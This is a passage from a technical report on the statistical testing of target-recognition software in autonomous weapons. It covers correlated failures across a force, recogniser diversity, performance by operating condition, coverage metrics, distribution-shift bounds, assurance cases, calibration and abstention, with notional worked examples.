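The scene can take the place of the common aiming error in the calculation. Suppose a weapon has a Pk of 0.85 in four scenes out of five and 0.10 in the fifth, where its recogniser usually fails. Its average Pk is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.70.

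If three shots at that average were independent, all three would fail with probability 0.3³, so at least one would succeed 97 per cent of the time. But all three weapons go to the same scene. They all fail with probability 0.15³ in a good scene and 0.9³ in the bad one, which gives

0.8 × 0.15³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.149

The chance that at least one of the three weapons succeeds is only 85 per cent. The average Pk of 0.70 is correct for one weapon sent to a random scene, but it is not enough to predict the result for three.

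Firing more weapons raises the chance of a kill only slowly, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the bad scene. Reaching 97 per cent takes 19 weapons, not three. If the Pk in the bad scene were zero, no number of weapons would raise the chance of a kill above 80 per cent.

The artillery crew could compensate for the shared error by spreading its aim. This does not work when recognition software misclassifies a tank under camouflage netting as a haystack, because changing the aim point does not change the classification. The nearest equivalent is to send weapons that differ in their software, sensors or direction of approach.

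### One hundred weapons and a 1 per cent error rate

Shared errors matter more for attacks on the wrong object, because the danger there is that many weapons go wrong at once. Suppose a military launches 100 weapons in one mission, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. The errors could be independent, or they could all come from a 2 per cent chance of meeting a scene that makes half of the weapons attack the wrong object.

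| | Independent errors | Errors from one kind of scene |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong-target attacks per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Missions with no wrong-target attack | 37% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 13 million | 2% |
| Average in the worst 5% of missions | 3.4 | 20 |
| Average in the worst 2% of missions | 4.1 | 50 |

With shared errors, the weapon usually looks safer. A military that flew 30 such missions, with 3,000 launches in total, would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no wrong-target attacks. Even if it saw none, it would still face a 2 per cent chance of about fifty wrong-target attacks in the next mission.

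### Warnings about a whole force failing together

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) raised this possibility in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the U.S. government. They warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, so "coherent failures" could occur across an operating force, possibly at the same moment. They add that before accepting a dangerous system, decision-makers normally want to hear that worse outcomes are rarer. That isn't true of the weapon with shared errors, since fifty wrong-target attacks in any one mission are far more likely than five.

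*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's armament, speed, range and ammunition. Scharre argues that militaries must add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation, because identical systems are likely to share a software flaw. Such a flaw could cause 100 drones with four missiles each to attack 400 wrong objects, compared with at most 100 for the same number of single-use munitions.

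Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" for an event that disables several seemingly independent systems. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut the grid power and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. Having many generators gave little protection because the same wave reached nearly all of them.

Scharre contrasts this with people, who make different mistakes, and thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same one. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure it, and his own account of the Patriot shootdowns weakens it. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had to approve the engagement, and its operator accepted the system's wrong classification. An army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operators who all defer to the same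 recognition software will repeat its mistakes.

Neither paper estimates how often coherent failures would happen. The papers better support the claim that the damage depends on how long a person takes to respond after the first error. Scharre compares an anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes with the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. If either type starts attacking friendly radars, its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

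A military could use this by launching in waves. Suppose the military in the example sends five of its 100 weapons first and cancels the rest if any of the five attacks a wrong object. In the bad scene, at least one will do so 97 per cent of the time, and the average number of wrong-target attacks falls from fifty to about four. However, someone has to see and judge the first results quickly, and the first wave warns the enemy.

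### Measures for a group of weapons

Within-scene correlation is the simplest measure of how far weapons err together. If p is the average error rate over all scenes, and the rate in each scene varies around it, then

ρ = (variance of the error rate between scenes) / (p × (1 − p))

The correlation ρ is 0 if every scene has the same error rate and 1 if the weapons in a scene always succeed or fail together. In the example with 100 weapons, it is 0.49. Dividing the number of weapons, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the effective number of independent weapons, which is about two in this example.

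Researchers who study shared models in lending and hiring call the problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it, and summarises their result as perfectly correlated errors wherever institutions use the same model. In practice the correlation is often lower, because inputs differ or the model's answers include some randomness. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model answering 50 forecasting questions, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Language models are very different from recognisers, but the errors followed the pattern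 that matters for weapons, with all ten copies wrong in too many cases.

To estimate ρ, testers need at least two weapons in each scene, and many scenes. Testing one weapon per scene lets them estimate the average error rate but not the correlation. Testing many weapons in only a few scenes can be worse. Suppose a team makes 1,000 launches, 100 in each of ten scenes. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of the ten scenes is of the bad kind, and then the team will see no wrong-target attacks. If it treats the launches as independent, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

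Two types of weapon can have the same average error rate and the same ρ but differ in how bad their worst missions are. For example, a type that goes wrong in 90 of 100 weapons in 0.6 per cent of scenes, and has an error rate of about 0.45 per cent in the rest, matches the weapon in the table on both measures. A commander might well judge the two differently, so analysts also need the distribution of wrong-target attacks per mission (the chance of none, one, two and so on). They can estimate it by running trials with as many weapons as a real mission would use, or by simulating missions from the error rates in each scene.

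The average over the worst few per cent of missions summarises that distribution in one number. Banks use the same measure for financial losses and call it expected shortfall. It works better than a percentile. The 95th percentile is three wrong-target attacks for the independent weapon and zero for the one with shared errors, which wrongly ranks the second as safer. The share of missions still has to be chosen carefully. For the weapon with shared errors, the worst 5 per cent includes harmless missions as well as disasters, and the average is 20 wrong-target attacks, a result that almost never occurs.

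This measure needs the most data. If 2 per cent of scenes are of the bad kind, a team needs 149 randomly chosen scenes for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. With 500 scenes it would find about ten, and its estimate of their frequency would still range from roughly 1 to 4 per cent. The team could save money by flying several sensors over each scene without warheads and running the software on the recordings, but it would still need as many scenes.

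To choose scenes at random, testers also need to know how often each kind occurs in war. Sparrow and colleagues think testers probably won't know this for autonomous systems, even when no enemy is influencing which scenes occur. An enemy who recreates the bad scene could raise its probability from 2 per cent to near certainty. The finding that half of the weapons go wrong in that scene is therefore more dependable than any estimate of how often the scene will occur.

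### Whether different models make different mistakes

Giving weapons different software can make their errors come in smaller groups. Suppose 50 of the 100 weapons run one recogniser and 50 run another, and 2 per cent of scenes are bad for each recogniser. If the two sets of bad scenes are unrelated, there is about a 4 per cent chance of 25 wrong-target attacks and a 0.04 per cent chance of 50. The average is still one wrong-target attack per mission. If half of each recogniser's bad scenes are also bad for the other, the chance of 50 rises to 1 per cent and the chance of 25 falls to 2 per cent.

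Alternatively, a weapon could carry two recognisers and attack only if both report a target. If each has an error rate of p, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is now the correlation between the two models' errors. At an error rate of 1 per cent, independent recognisers would both be wrong once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.6, they would both be wrong about 60 times in 10,000, so adding the second recogniser would remove only 40 per cent of the errors.

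A correlation of that size is realistic for small image networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports error correlations for pairs of networks trained on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs. Pairs with the same training data, design and method of setting the starting values had correlations of 0.71 and 0.73. Pairs that differed in all three still had correlations of 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all the reduction came from using different training data, and changing the design barely mattered.

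They also trained networks to make unrelated errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. To crudely imitate different sensors, they gave each network a view of the same digit from a different direction. This reduced correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match independent systems.

Proving that two recognisers are nearly independent also takes many trials. Suppose a developer wants to show that two recognisers, each of which fails once in a thousand trials, fail together only once in a million. If the developer could assume independence, a few thousand trials of each would be enough. Gottschalk and colleagues show that testing the assumption takes millions of trials, about as many as testing the pair directly.

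*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study by researchers at two insurance companies, gives somewhat more support to mixing recognisers. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks (a design widely used for images) were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The models were small, and the researchers did not try to make them accurate. A military would probably not want a random forest as its second recogniser, because convolutional networks are usually much better with images. If the second recogniser has a wrong-target rate of 2 per cent instead of 1, putting it in half of the weapons raises the average from 1 to 1.5 wrong-target attacks per mission.

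Even recognisers bought from two different companies may not err independently. Li and colleagues adapted general-purpose image models to several tasks and found that some of these models led to higher error rates than others whatever the task. This finding is about average error rates, so it does not prove that two recognisers built on the same model would mistake the same bus for a tank. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, more so if they are larger or come from the same company, and concluded that using several "is not a panacea".

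Some of this correlation may arise only because some targets are harder to identify than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones will agree more often than expected from their average accuracies, even if neither influences the other. The cause hardly matters to a commander, because the weapons fail together either way. It matters more to a buyer, because if a tank is so well hidden that a photograph barely shows it, a second model working from the same photograph will not help much, while a radar or heat sensor might.

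A buyer should compare combinations of recognisers by how often they fail together, not by the accuracy of each one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes this for sets of models in general. The buyer needs to run all the candidates on the same images and keep each one's result for every image, because nobody can work out from separate accuracy figures how often the recognisers fail on the same image.

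Staggered releases, in which part of the force keeps the old software while the rest receives the new, are a weaker form of mixing. They limit the damage from a fault that the update introduced, but do much less about a gap that both versions have because they were trained on the same images. The correlations above 0.7 between networks trained separately on the same data suggest that most errors would come from such shared gaps. The old version may also lack a correction that the troops using it need.

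## Performance stated by operating condition

The JDAM bomb has two published accuracy figures, one for flights with GPS and one for flights without it. Some testers want to report the accuracy of learned recognisers by condition too, but with many more conditions. They would replace the single error rate with one for each condition, and commanders would use the weapon only in conditions where the error rate is acceptable. Testers call this range of conditions the performance envelope.

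The notional results below come from 1,000 tests of one recogniser. Each time it misidentified an object counts as an error. The last column gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, using the same reasoning as for the fuze.

| Background | View | Tests | Errors | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | Slanting | 400 | 8 | 2% | 3.6% |
| Sand | Overhead | 150 | 3 | 2% | 5.1% |
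| Forest | Slanting | 250 | 5 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Forest | Overhead | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| Snow | Slanting | 100 | 3 | 3% | 7.6% |
| Snow | Overhead | 20 | 8 | 40% | 61% |
| All | All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 4.0% |

This recogniser's overall error rate would be acceptable to a military that allows up to 5 per cent. But it gets 40 per cent of objects wrong when they are seen from above on snow, and a unit flying overhead missions in winter might operate almost entirely in those conditions. Measuring each factor separately greatly understates the problem, because the error rate is 5.6 per cent for all overhead views and 9.2 per cent for all snow.

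### Listing the factors

A team that wants to map performance by operating condition has to decide which conditions to include. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook lists dozens, including humidity, sun angle, vegetation, pedestrians, wildlife and enemy actions, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Far fewer combinations may matter. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on gaps in training data, gives the example of wearable sensors, whose software can correct for a device's orientation so that different orientations no longer need separate tests.

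One way to find which operating conditions affect performance is to leave each one out of the training data in turn. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes such a method, which researchers first developed for Project Maven. They train a separate model for each condition, leaving out images with that condition but keeping the total number of images the same. They then compare how the models perform on images with and without the missing condition. If leaving out evening images lowers performance, time of day is one of the conditions by which performance should be stated.

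The researchers tried this with 31 small detectors and a public collection of overhead images of aircraft. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day had statistically significant effects on both precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). Season affected only recall. A randomly generated factor, included as a check, had no significant effect. They do not list camera tilt among the significant factors, perhaps because the camera pointed down fairly steeply in all of these images. Viewing angle could still matter for a weapon that also detects targets from the side.

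The method requires many more models if the team also wants to know which conditions are harmful in combination. With five factors of six conditions each, leaving out each condition in turn takes 30 models, but leaving out each pair of conditions from different factors takes 360. The method also works only for factors that someone recorded. If nobody noted which vehicles were muddy, the team cannot train a model without the muddy ones.

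### Designing the trials

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics about choosing which combinations to test. Its most basic rule is to avoid changing two things together. If a team tests slanting views only over sand and overhead views only over snow, it cannot tell whether the snow or the angle caused the errors. Simpson's account of the recogniser that fell to 25 per cent accuracy has this weakness.

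Testing every combination avoids the problem but quickly becomes impractical. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. A covering array is a much smaller set of trials in which every pair of settings appears at least once, and for these ten factors six trials are enough. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) notes that software testers use such arrays because a few interactions between components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software.

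One test per combination of conditions may not be enough for a learned model. An ordinary program that fails on a combination will usually fail on it every time, but a recogniser with a 40 per cent error rate will pass a single trial more often than not. A team therefore needs many trials at each of the six settings, and even then six settings are too few to separate the effects of ten factors.

The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook recommends running large batches of cheap simulations first, then using expensive live trials where the outcome is in doubt, because a test with a predictable result adds little evidence. In the example, the team could have moved 150 of its 400 tests on slanting views of sand to overhead views of snow. If sand had still shown 2 per cent errors, the upper limit on its error rate would have risen only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent, and the team would have had 170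 tests instead of 20 in the worst cell of the table. But this works only if the simulation also fails on snow, or the team has another reason to test there.

### Filling the gaps with a model

No team can test every cell of a large map, so analysts fit a model that estimates error rates in the untested ones. A common choice is logistic regression, which in its simplest form multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed number for each condition:

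odds of an error = base odds × multiplier for snow × multiplier for overhead view

Suppose the team in the example had not tested overhead views of snow. In slanting views, the error rate is 2 per cent for sand and 3 per cent for snow, so snow multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.5. For sand, the error rate is 2 per cent from both angles, so an overhead view multiplies the odds by 1. The model would then predict an error rate of 3 per cent for overhead views of snow, but the rate in the real tests was 40 per cent.

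An extra multiplier for snow and overhead view together, which statisticians call an interaction term, would correct the prediction. It would have to be about 22, and the team could find that value only by running the tests it skipped. Estimating between measured points on a scale such as image resolution is usually safer because performance is more likely to change gradually.

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that characterising a system across an operating region takes a lot of test data, which is scarce early in development. Teams are therefore likely to rely most on the fitted model early on, when they have the least evidence that it is right.

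### Drawing the envelope and staying inside it

With a 5 per cent threshold, the example's envelope includes only slanting views of sand and forest, because only their upper limits are below 5 per cent. Overhead views of snow are clearly outside, and the other three cells are undecided. Overhead views of sand have the same measured error rate as slanting ones and are excluded only because the team ran 150 tests on them instead of 400. If a map showed all four excluded cells in red, readers could not tell the known failure from the cells with too few tests.

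Using six upper limits instead of one also raises the chance of error. Each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 26 per cent. On a map with hundreds of cells, some limits will almost certainly be too low unless the team sets a higher confidence level for each, which requires more tests.

Restricting use to the envelope is easy when the commander knows or controls the condition, as with an order not to fly overhead missions over snow. An order not to attack vehicles under netting is harder to follow, because nobody may know about the netting until the weapon arrives. The guidebook suggests an onboard monitor that intervenes when the system encounters conditions outside its limits, but the monitor has to detect the condition, and an enemy will try to hide it.

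### Certification by task

A military can also define permitted use by task. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook compares task-based certification to the way human operators gain qualifications one at a time during training. Testers break a mission into tasks and subtasks and build realistic scenarios with varied environments, threats and unexpected events. They score the system on measures such as accuracy, completion time and safety. The system can enter service only for the tasks it passes, and its developers can bring it back later to qualify for more. Testers withhold certification for any task where they lack enough proof that the system is trustworthy.

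The guidebook lists several drawbacks of the method. Realistic scenarios and suitable measures take a long time to develop, and the tests may need expensive simulators, sites and experts. Scoring complex decisions is partly subjective. The method also assumes that the system will keep gaining abilities, but some uses may not require this. The only further reading the guidebook suggests on the method is a 2014 paper about requirements for information systems, so the method has probably been used little with weapons.

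The comparison with human training is also weak. An examiner who passes a driver on dry roads can safely assume that the driver will still recognise a bus in the snow, but nobody can safely assume this of a weapon's target-recognition software. A task such as "attack armoured vehicles on roads" covers summer and winter, vehicles in the open and under netting, and views from an angle and from overhead, so a certificate needs to list the tested conditions as well as the task.

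### Counting tested combinations

Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of conditions a set of data includes. For pairs, it is

coverage = pairs of conditions that appear in the data / all possible pairs

The same formula works for combinations of three or more. In this small example, the training data include four situations, and the weapon encounters three in use.

| Data | Background | View | Vehicle |
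|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sand | Slanting | In the open |
| Training | Sand | Overhead | In the open |
| Training | Forest | Slanting | Under netting |
| Training | Snow | Slanting | In the open |
| Use | Snow | Overhead | In the open |
| Use | Snow | Slanting | Under netting |
| Use | Forest | Slanting | Under netting |

Three backgrounds, two views and two states of concealment make 16 possible pairs: six of background and view, six of background and concealment, and four of view and concealment. The training data contain ten of them, so coverage is 62.5 per cent.

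A low figure may not matter if the missing pairs never occur in the field. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two sets of data with each other instead of with every possible combination. Their measure, set difference coverage, is

set difference = pairs in the use data that are missing from training / all pairs in the use data

The use data contain eight pairs of conditions. Two of them, snow with an overhead view and snow with netting, are missing from the training data, so the set difference is 25 per cent. Snow, overhead views and netting each appear in the training data, so a list of single conditions would have shown no gap.

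Coverage counts a pair as present even if it appears only once. In the table of 1,000 tests, coverage is 100 per cent because all six pairs of background and view appear, although one pair has only 20 tests. *Blind-Spot Mass* instead sets a minimum amount of data, and a condition with less than that counts as poorly supported. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of meeting something new, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a unit records 1,000 situations and 60 combinations of conditions appear only once, about 6 per cent of future situations should involve a combination missing from the record, assuming they come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

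### Whether coverage predicts errors

Cody and colleagues tested the set difference on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and then showed it digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dark the image was, and where a second network placed it on a learned map of similar images.

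| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in rotated images missing from training | Pairs in training missing from rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Only the last column rises steadily as accuracy falls. The third column gives the share of what the weapon meets that was missing from its training, which a user would naturally want to know. That share is 7 per cent both at 15 degrees, where the network is right 95 per cent of the time, and at 75 degrees, where it is right 20 per cent of the time.

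The set difference was more useful for identifying difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 18 per cent of images with at least one missing pair and on 49 per cent of images with none. A tester could use missing pairs to build a harder test, but could not treat the other images as safe, because the network got about half of them wrong.

The result also depended heavily on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the learned map, coverage no longer correlated with errors, because rotation barely affects whether a digit has a loop or how dark it is. A team testing a weapon would have the same problem if its list of factors omitted whatever the enemy had changed. Cody and colleagues' list also includes the true digit, so nobody can calculate these figures without labelled images.

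In another of their experiments, two networks both scored 99 per cent on digits rotated by 15 degrees. One had trained only on that angle, and the other on 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first network's accuracy works out to about 73 per cent and the second's to about 85 per cent. The second network had the advantage of more training images, including some at 30 degrees, but the comparison still shows that two recognisers with the same test score can differ in accuracy when conditions change.

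*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) looked for the same relationship in six small public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. In nearly every case, the combinations in correctly classified items differed clearly from those in incorrectly classified items. Describing the items by learned features instead of the original ones made the difference larger in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it about the same in five and made it smaller in three, all of which used the rice data.

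Part of the difference may come from group size. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from each group, and a small group will usually miss more than a large one, whatever it contains. Most of their classifiers were right more often than wrong, so the incorrect group was usually smaller. They also learned the features from all of the data, including the test items and their labels, which a tester would not have before a weapon entered service.

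The evidence supports using coverage to find gaps in a test plan, but not to predict an error rate. Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center have built a software tool for calculating coverage, but the center describes the whole subject of test adequacy for learned models as "nascent".

### The worst cell

An analyst who doesn't know how often each condition will occur can still state a bound. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates in the cells, and an average cannot be higher than its largest member:

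overall error rate in use ≤ error rate in the worst cell

This is true for any mix of the tested conditions, including one that an enemy chooses. In the table of 1,000 tests, the worst cell has an error rate of 40 per cent, with an upper limit of 61 per cent. A bound of 61 per cent is of very little use to a planner when the weapon's average error rate is 3 per cent. The bound becomes useful once the commander rules out overhead views of snow, because the highest upper limit among the remaining cells is 9.4 per cent.

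Chance can also make the worst cell look worse than it is. Suppose a recogniser has a true error rate of 3 per cent in each of 100 cells, and a team runs 50 tests in each. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one cell will show an error rate of 10 per cent or more. The team should repeat the tests in the worst cells before it concludes that their true error rates are higher.

The bound also assumes that the error rate within each cell stays the same. If "snow" meant fresh snow in the tests and half-melted snow in the field, the true error rate could be higher than the rate given for any cell on the map.

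### A bound on any change of conditions

Another bound allows for conditions that nobody listed. It uses total variation distance, written δ, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between test and use. If the situations fall into separate conditions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on in the test, and q₁, q₂ and so on in use, then

δ = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

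An error by the weapon is one such event, so its probability can rise by no more than δ:

error rate in use ≤ error rate in the test + δ

With a test error rate of 2 per cent and a δ of 0.10, the error rate in use is at most 12 per cent. The added 10 percentage points allow for the possibility that a tenth of the situations in use are new and the weapon fails in all of them.

This bound is usually far too pessimistic. Suppose a recogniser's error rate is 2 per cent on bare ground and 3 per cent on snow, and snow makes up 20 per cent of the test but 70 per cent of use. If nothing else changes, the error rate rises from 2.2 per cent in the test to 2.7 per cent in use. But δ is 0.5, so the bound only guarantees a rate below 52.2 per cent. If the test error rate is 2 per cent and the highest acceptable rate is 3 per cent, the bound is enough to approve the weapon only when δ is 0.01 or less,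 and few real changes of theatre or season would be that small.

The bound cannot be tightened without information about which situations cause errors, because the weapon might fail every time in the new situations.

Estimating δ is also hard. Before a weapon's first use there are no data from the field, and later samples can be misleading. Suppose the 14,400 combinations of conditions from the earlier count are all equally likely. If a team draws 1,000 situations for a test and another 1,000 from the same distribution for comparison, the two samples will have few combinations in common. An analyst who put the raw frequencies into the formula would get a δ of about 0.93, although the true value is zero.

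Grouping the situations into a few broad conditions makes the estimate steadier but can hide the change that matters. If 20 per cent of the situations in both testing and use involve snow, the δ for snow is zero. But if the enemy has welded cages onto all of its vehicles since the test, the δ for the images themselves could be close to one.

### Unknown sampling distributions

The main objection to maps and bounds is that testers cannot know enough about the situations in which an autonomous system will work. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the possible combinations of inputs, memory, mission and action are too numerous for anyone to test even a representative sample. They argue that statistical sampling does not solve this because the distributions to sample from are likely to be unknown. Testers have no list of the scenes a weapon will meet in its next war, as pollsters have lists of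 voters.

A map partly avoids this objection because its figures do not depend on how often each condition occurs. An error rate of 40 per cent for overhead views of snow can be correct whether such views make up 1 or 90 per cent of missions. But the objection still applies within each cell, because the 20 tests on snow are representative only if their mix of fresh, dirty and melting snow matches the mix in the field, which testers may not know either.

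Sparrow and colleagues also doubt that design of experiments can guarantee adequate coverage, because these systems respond to changes in their inputs in such complex ways. The regression that predicted 3 per cent instead of 40 failed for this reason. They think standard testing works well for simple systems, though, such as anti-lock brakes or systems that combine information from a few sensors. A team can check how serious the problem is for a particular recogniser by adding tests between the conditions it has already tried. If the error rates there are close to what the model predicted, the team can place more trust in the rest of the map.

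They suggest searching efficiently for the situations in which a system fails, and adding instruments that show whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the choice of action. They also propose arguing for dependability from all the available evidence. As precedents, they cite flight safety, medical devices and weapons containing explosives. Militaries field explosive weapons after analyses put the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, which no one could establish by testing whole weapons.

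Separate safety devices are one way to reach such a figure. If each of three devices fails once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. A few hundred tests of each device can provide reasonable evidence of its failure rate. The precedent does not transfer directly to a recogniser, which has no such separate parts, but a military can put separate safeguards around it.

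### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe and fit for a particular use. Its writers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check, and attach evidence to each. They also record possible "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine a claim, and how they dealt with each one.

Suppose a navy wants to use an autonomous weapon only in a stretch of sea it has closed to civilian shipping. The navy's main claim is that the weapon will attack a civilian ship in no more than one mission in 1,000.

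| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian ship enters the area in at most one mission in 50 | Shipping records, patrol reports | Fighting elsewhere diverts ships into the area |
| The weapon stays inside the area | Navigation tests with and without jamming | Stronger jamming than in the tests |
| The recogniser misreports at most one civilian ship in 20 | Live tests and recorded images, by condition | Fishing boats unlike those in the tests |

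If at most one civilian ship enters on any mission, multiplying the first and third figures gives one mission in 1,000. Even if the recogniser misreported every civilian ship, the figure would rise only to one in 50, provided the first two claims hold. This worst-case bound does not depend on the recogniser, and it is useful because the navy has limited what the weapon can encounter.

The evidence in an assurance case can come from simulation, mathematical analysis, live trials and monitoring in use. The guidebook states that no single method is sufficient for an autonomous system. Methods that examine huge numbers of situations rely on simplifying assumptions, and the most realistic trials are too expensive to repeat often. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* adds that contractors, development testers and operational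 testers work separately and with different aims, so their results are hard to combine.

Pooling the simulated and live results would be a mistake. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 errors in 10,000 simulated encounters and three in 50 live ones. The pooled error rate is about 1 per cent, almost the same as the simulated rate. But if the true rate were 1 per cent, three or more errors in 50 live encounters would occur only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The simulation has probably left something out. In such a case, the guidebook advises finding and repairing the fault in the simulation, then running the large batch again.

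According to the guidebook, assurance cases take a lot of time and resources, and those for complex systems can become hard to manage. It is also difficult to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If the navy is 95 per cent sure of each of its three smaller claims, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent, and the 95 per cent may be partly opinion. The calculation also leaves out any defeater that nobody thought of.

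The sampling distribution is also still unknown, and the uncertainty is now mainly about how often civilian ships enter the area. But a naval officer can compare the claimed frequency with last week's patrol reports and withdraw the weapon if traffic has increased, whereas no officer could tell whether the total variation distance between two sets of images was still below 0.01.

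## Confidence scores, abstention and statistical guarantees

A table of error rates by condition assigns the same error rate to all vehicles seen from above on snow, whether they are in plain view or half buried, but a recogniser's scores differ from one object to the next. In most recognisers, a final step called softmax converts the raw outputs into positive numbers, one for each label, that add up to 100 per cent. The highest number is the model's confidence. A weapon that attacks when confidence exceeds a set threshold relies on that number to reflect how likely the label is to be correct.

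### Calibration error

A recogniser is calibrated if it is right about 90 times in every 100 answers to which it gives 90 per cent confidence, and similarly at other levels. To check this, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. A graph of the comparison is called a reliability diagram. *Learning to Calibrate for Reliable Visual Fire Detection* (2025) describes the diagram and a single number that summarises it, the expected calibration error:

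calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

The notional table below covers 1,000 images from a test range and 1,000 taken in snow.

| Confidence | Average in bin | Range: answers | Range: correct | Snow: answers | Snow: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 100 | 52% | 100 | 40% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 100 | 63% | 150 | 44% |
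| 70–80% | 75% | 150 | 74% | 200 | 48% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 250 | 84% | 250 | 52% |
| 90–100% | 96% | 400 | 95% | 300 | 57% |

On the range, the calibration error is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.3 percentage points. In snow it is 30 points. The share of correct answers fell from 82 to 50 per cent, but average confidence fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. (Simpson's recogniser, with 90 per cent confidence and 25 per cent accuracy, had a gap of about 65 points.)

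Engineers calibrate a model by fitting a correction to labelled images, for example by scaling all the raw outputs by a common factor until confidence matches accuracy. Calibration fails after a shift because the correction reflects how often each score went with a correct answer on those images only. If a snow-covered haystack produces the same score as a tank, and the labelled images included no such haystacks, the correction is wrong for that score.

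Even a change in the mix of objects can make confidence scores inaccurate. Suppose half the objects on a test range are targets, and 90 per cent of the objects that score 90 per cent are targets. Where only one object in 50 is a target, that share falls to about 16 per cent. An analyst who knows the new mix can correct every score with the earlier odds calculation, but no similar calculation can correct for a new background.

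A low calibration error can also mislead. A recogniser that is right 82 per cent of the time and gives every object a confidence of 82 per cent has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help in choosing which answers to trust. Errors in different conditions can cancel out. If answers with 90 per cent confidence are right 98 per cent of the time on sand and 82 per cent in snow, a test with equal numbers of each shows perfect calibration. Testers can avoid this by measuring calibration separately in each condition, as *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) does when it plots the calibration of land-cover models for cloudy and cloud-free areas.

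### Refusing the least certain cases

Abstention is a rule by which the system declines to engage, or refers the case to a person, when its evidence is too weak. The simplest rule is a minimum confidence. Raising the minimum usually lowers the error rate on the cases the system still decides, but it decides fewer of them. Testers plot the error rate against the share of cases decided. (Papers on abstention call this share "coverage", which has nothing to do with test coverage.) These are some points on the two curves for the recogniser above:

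| Minimum confidence | Range: share decided | Range: error rate | Snow: share decided | Snow: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.4% | 100% | 49.7% |
| 60% | 90% | 15.1% | 90% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 80% | 12.4% | 75% | 47.1% |
| 80% | 65% | 9.2% | 55% | 45.3% |
| 90% | 40% | 5.0% | 30% | 43.0% |

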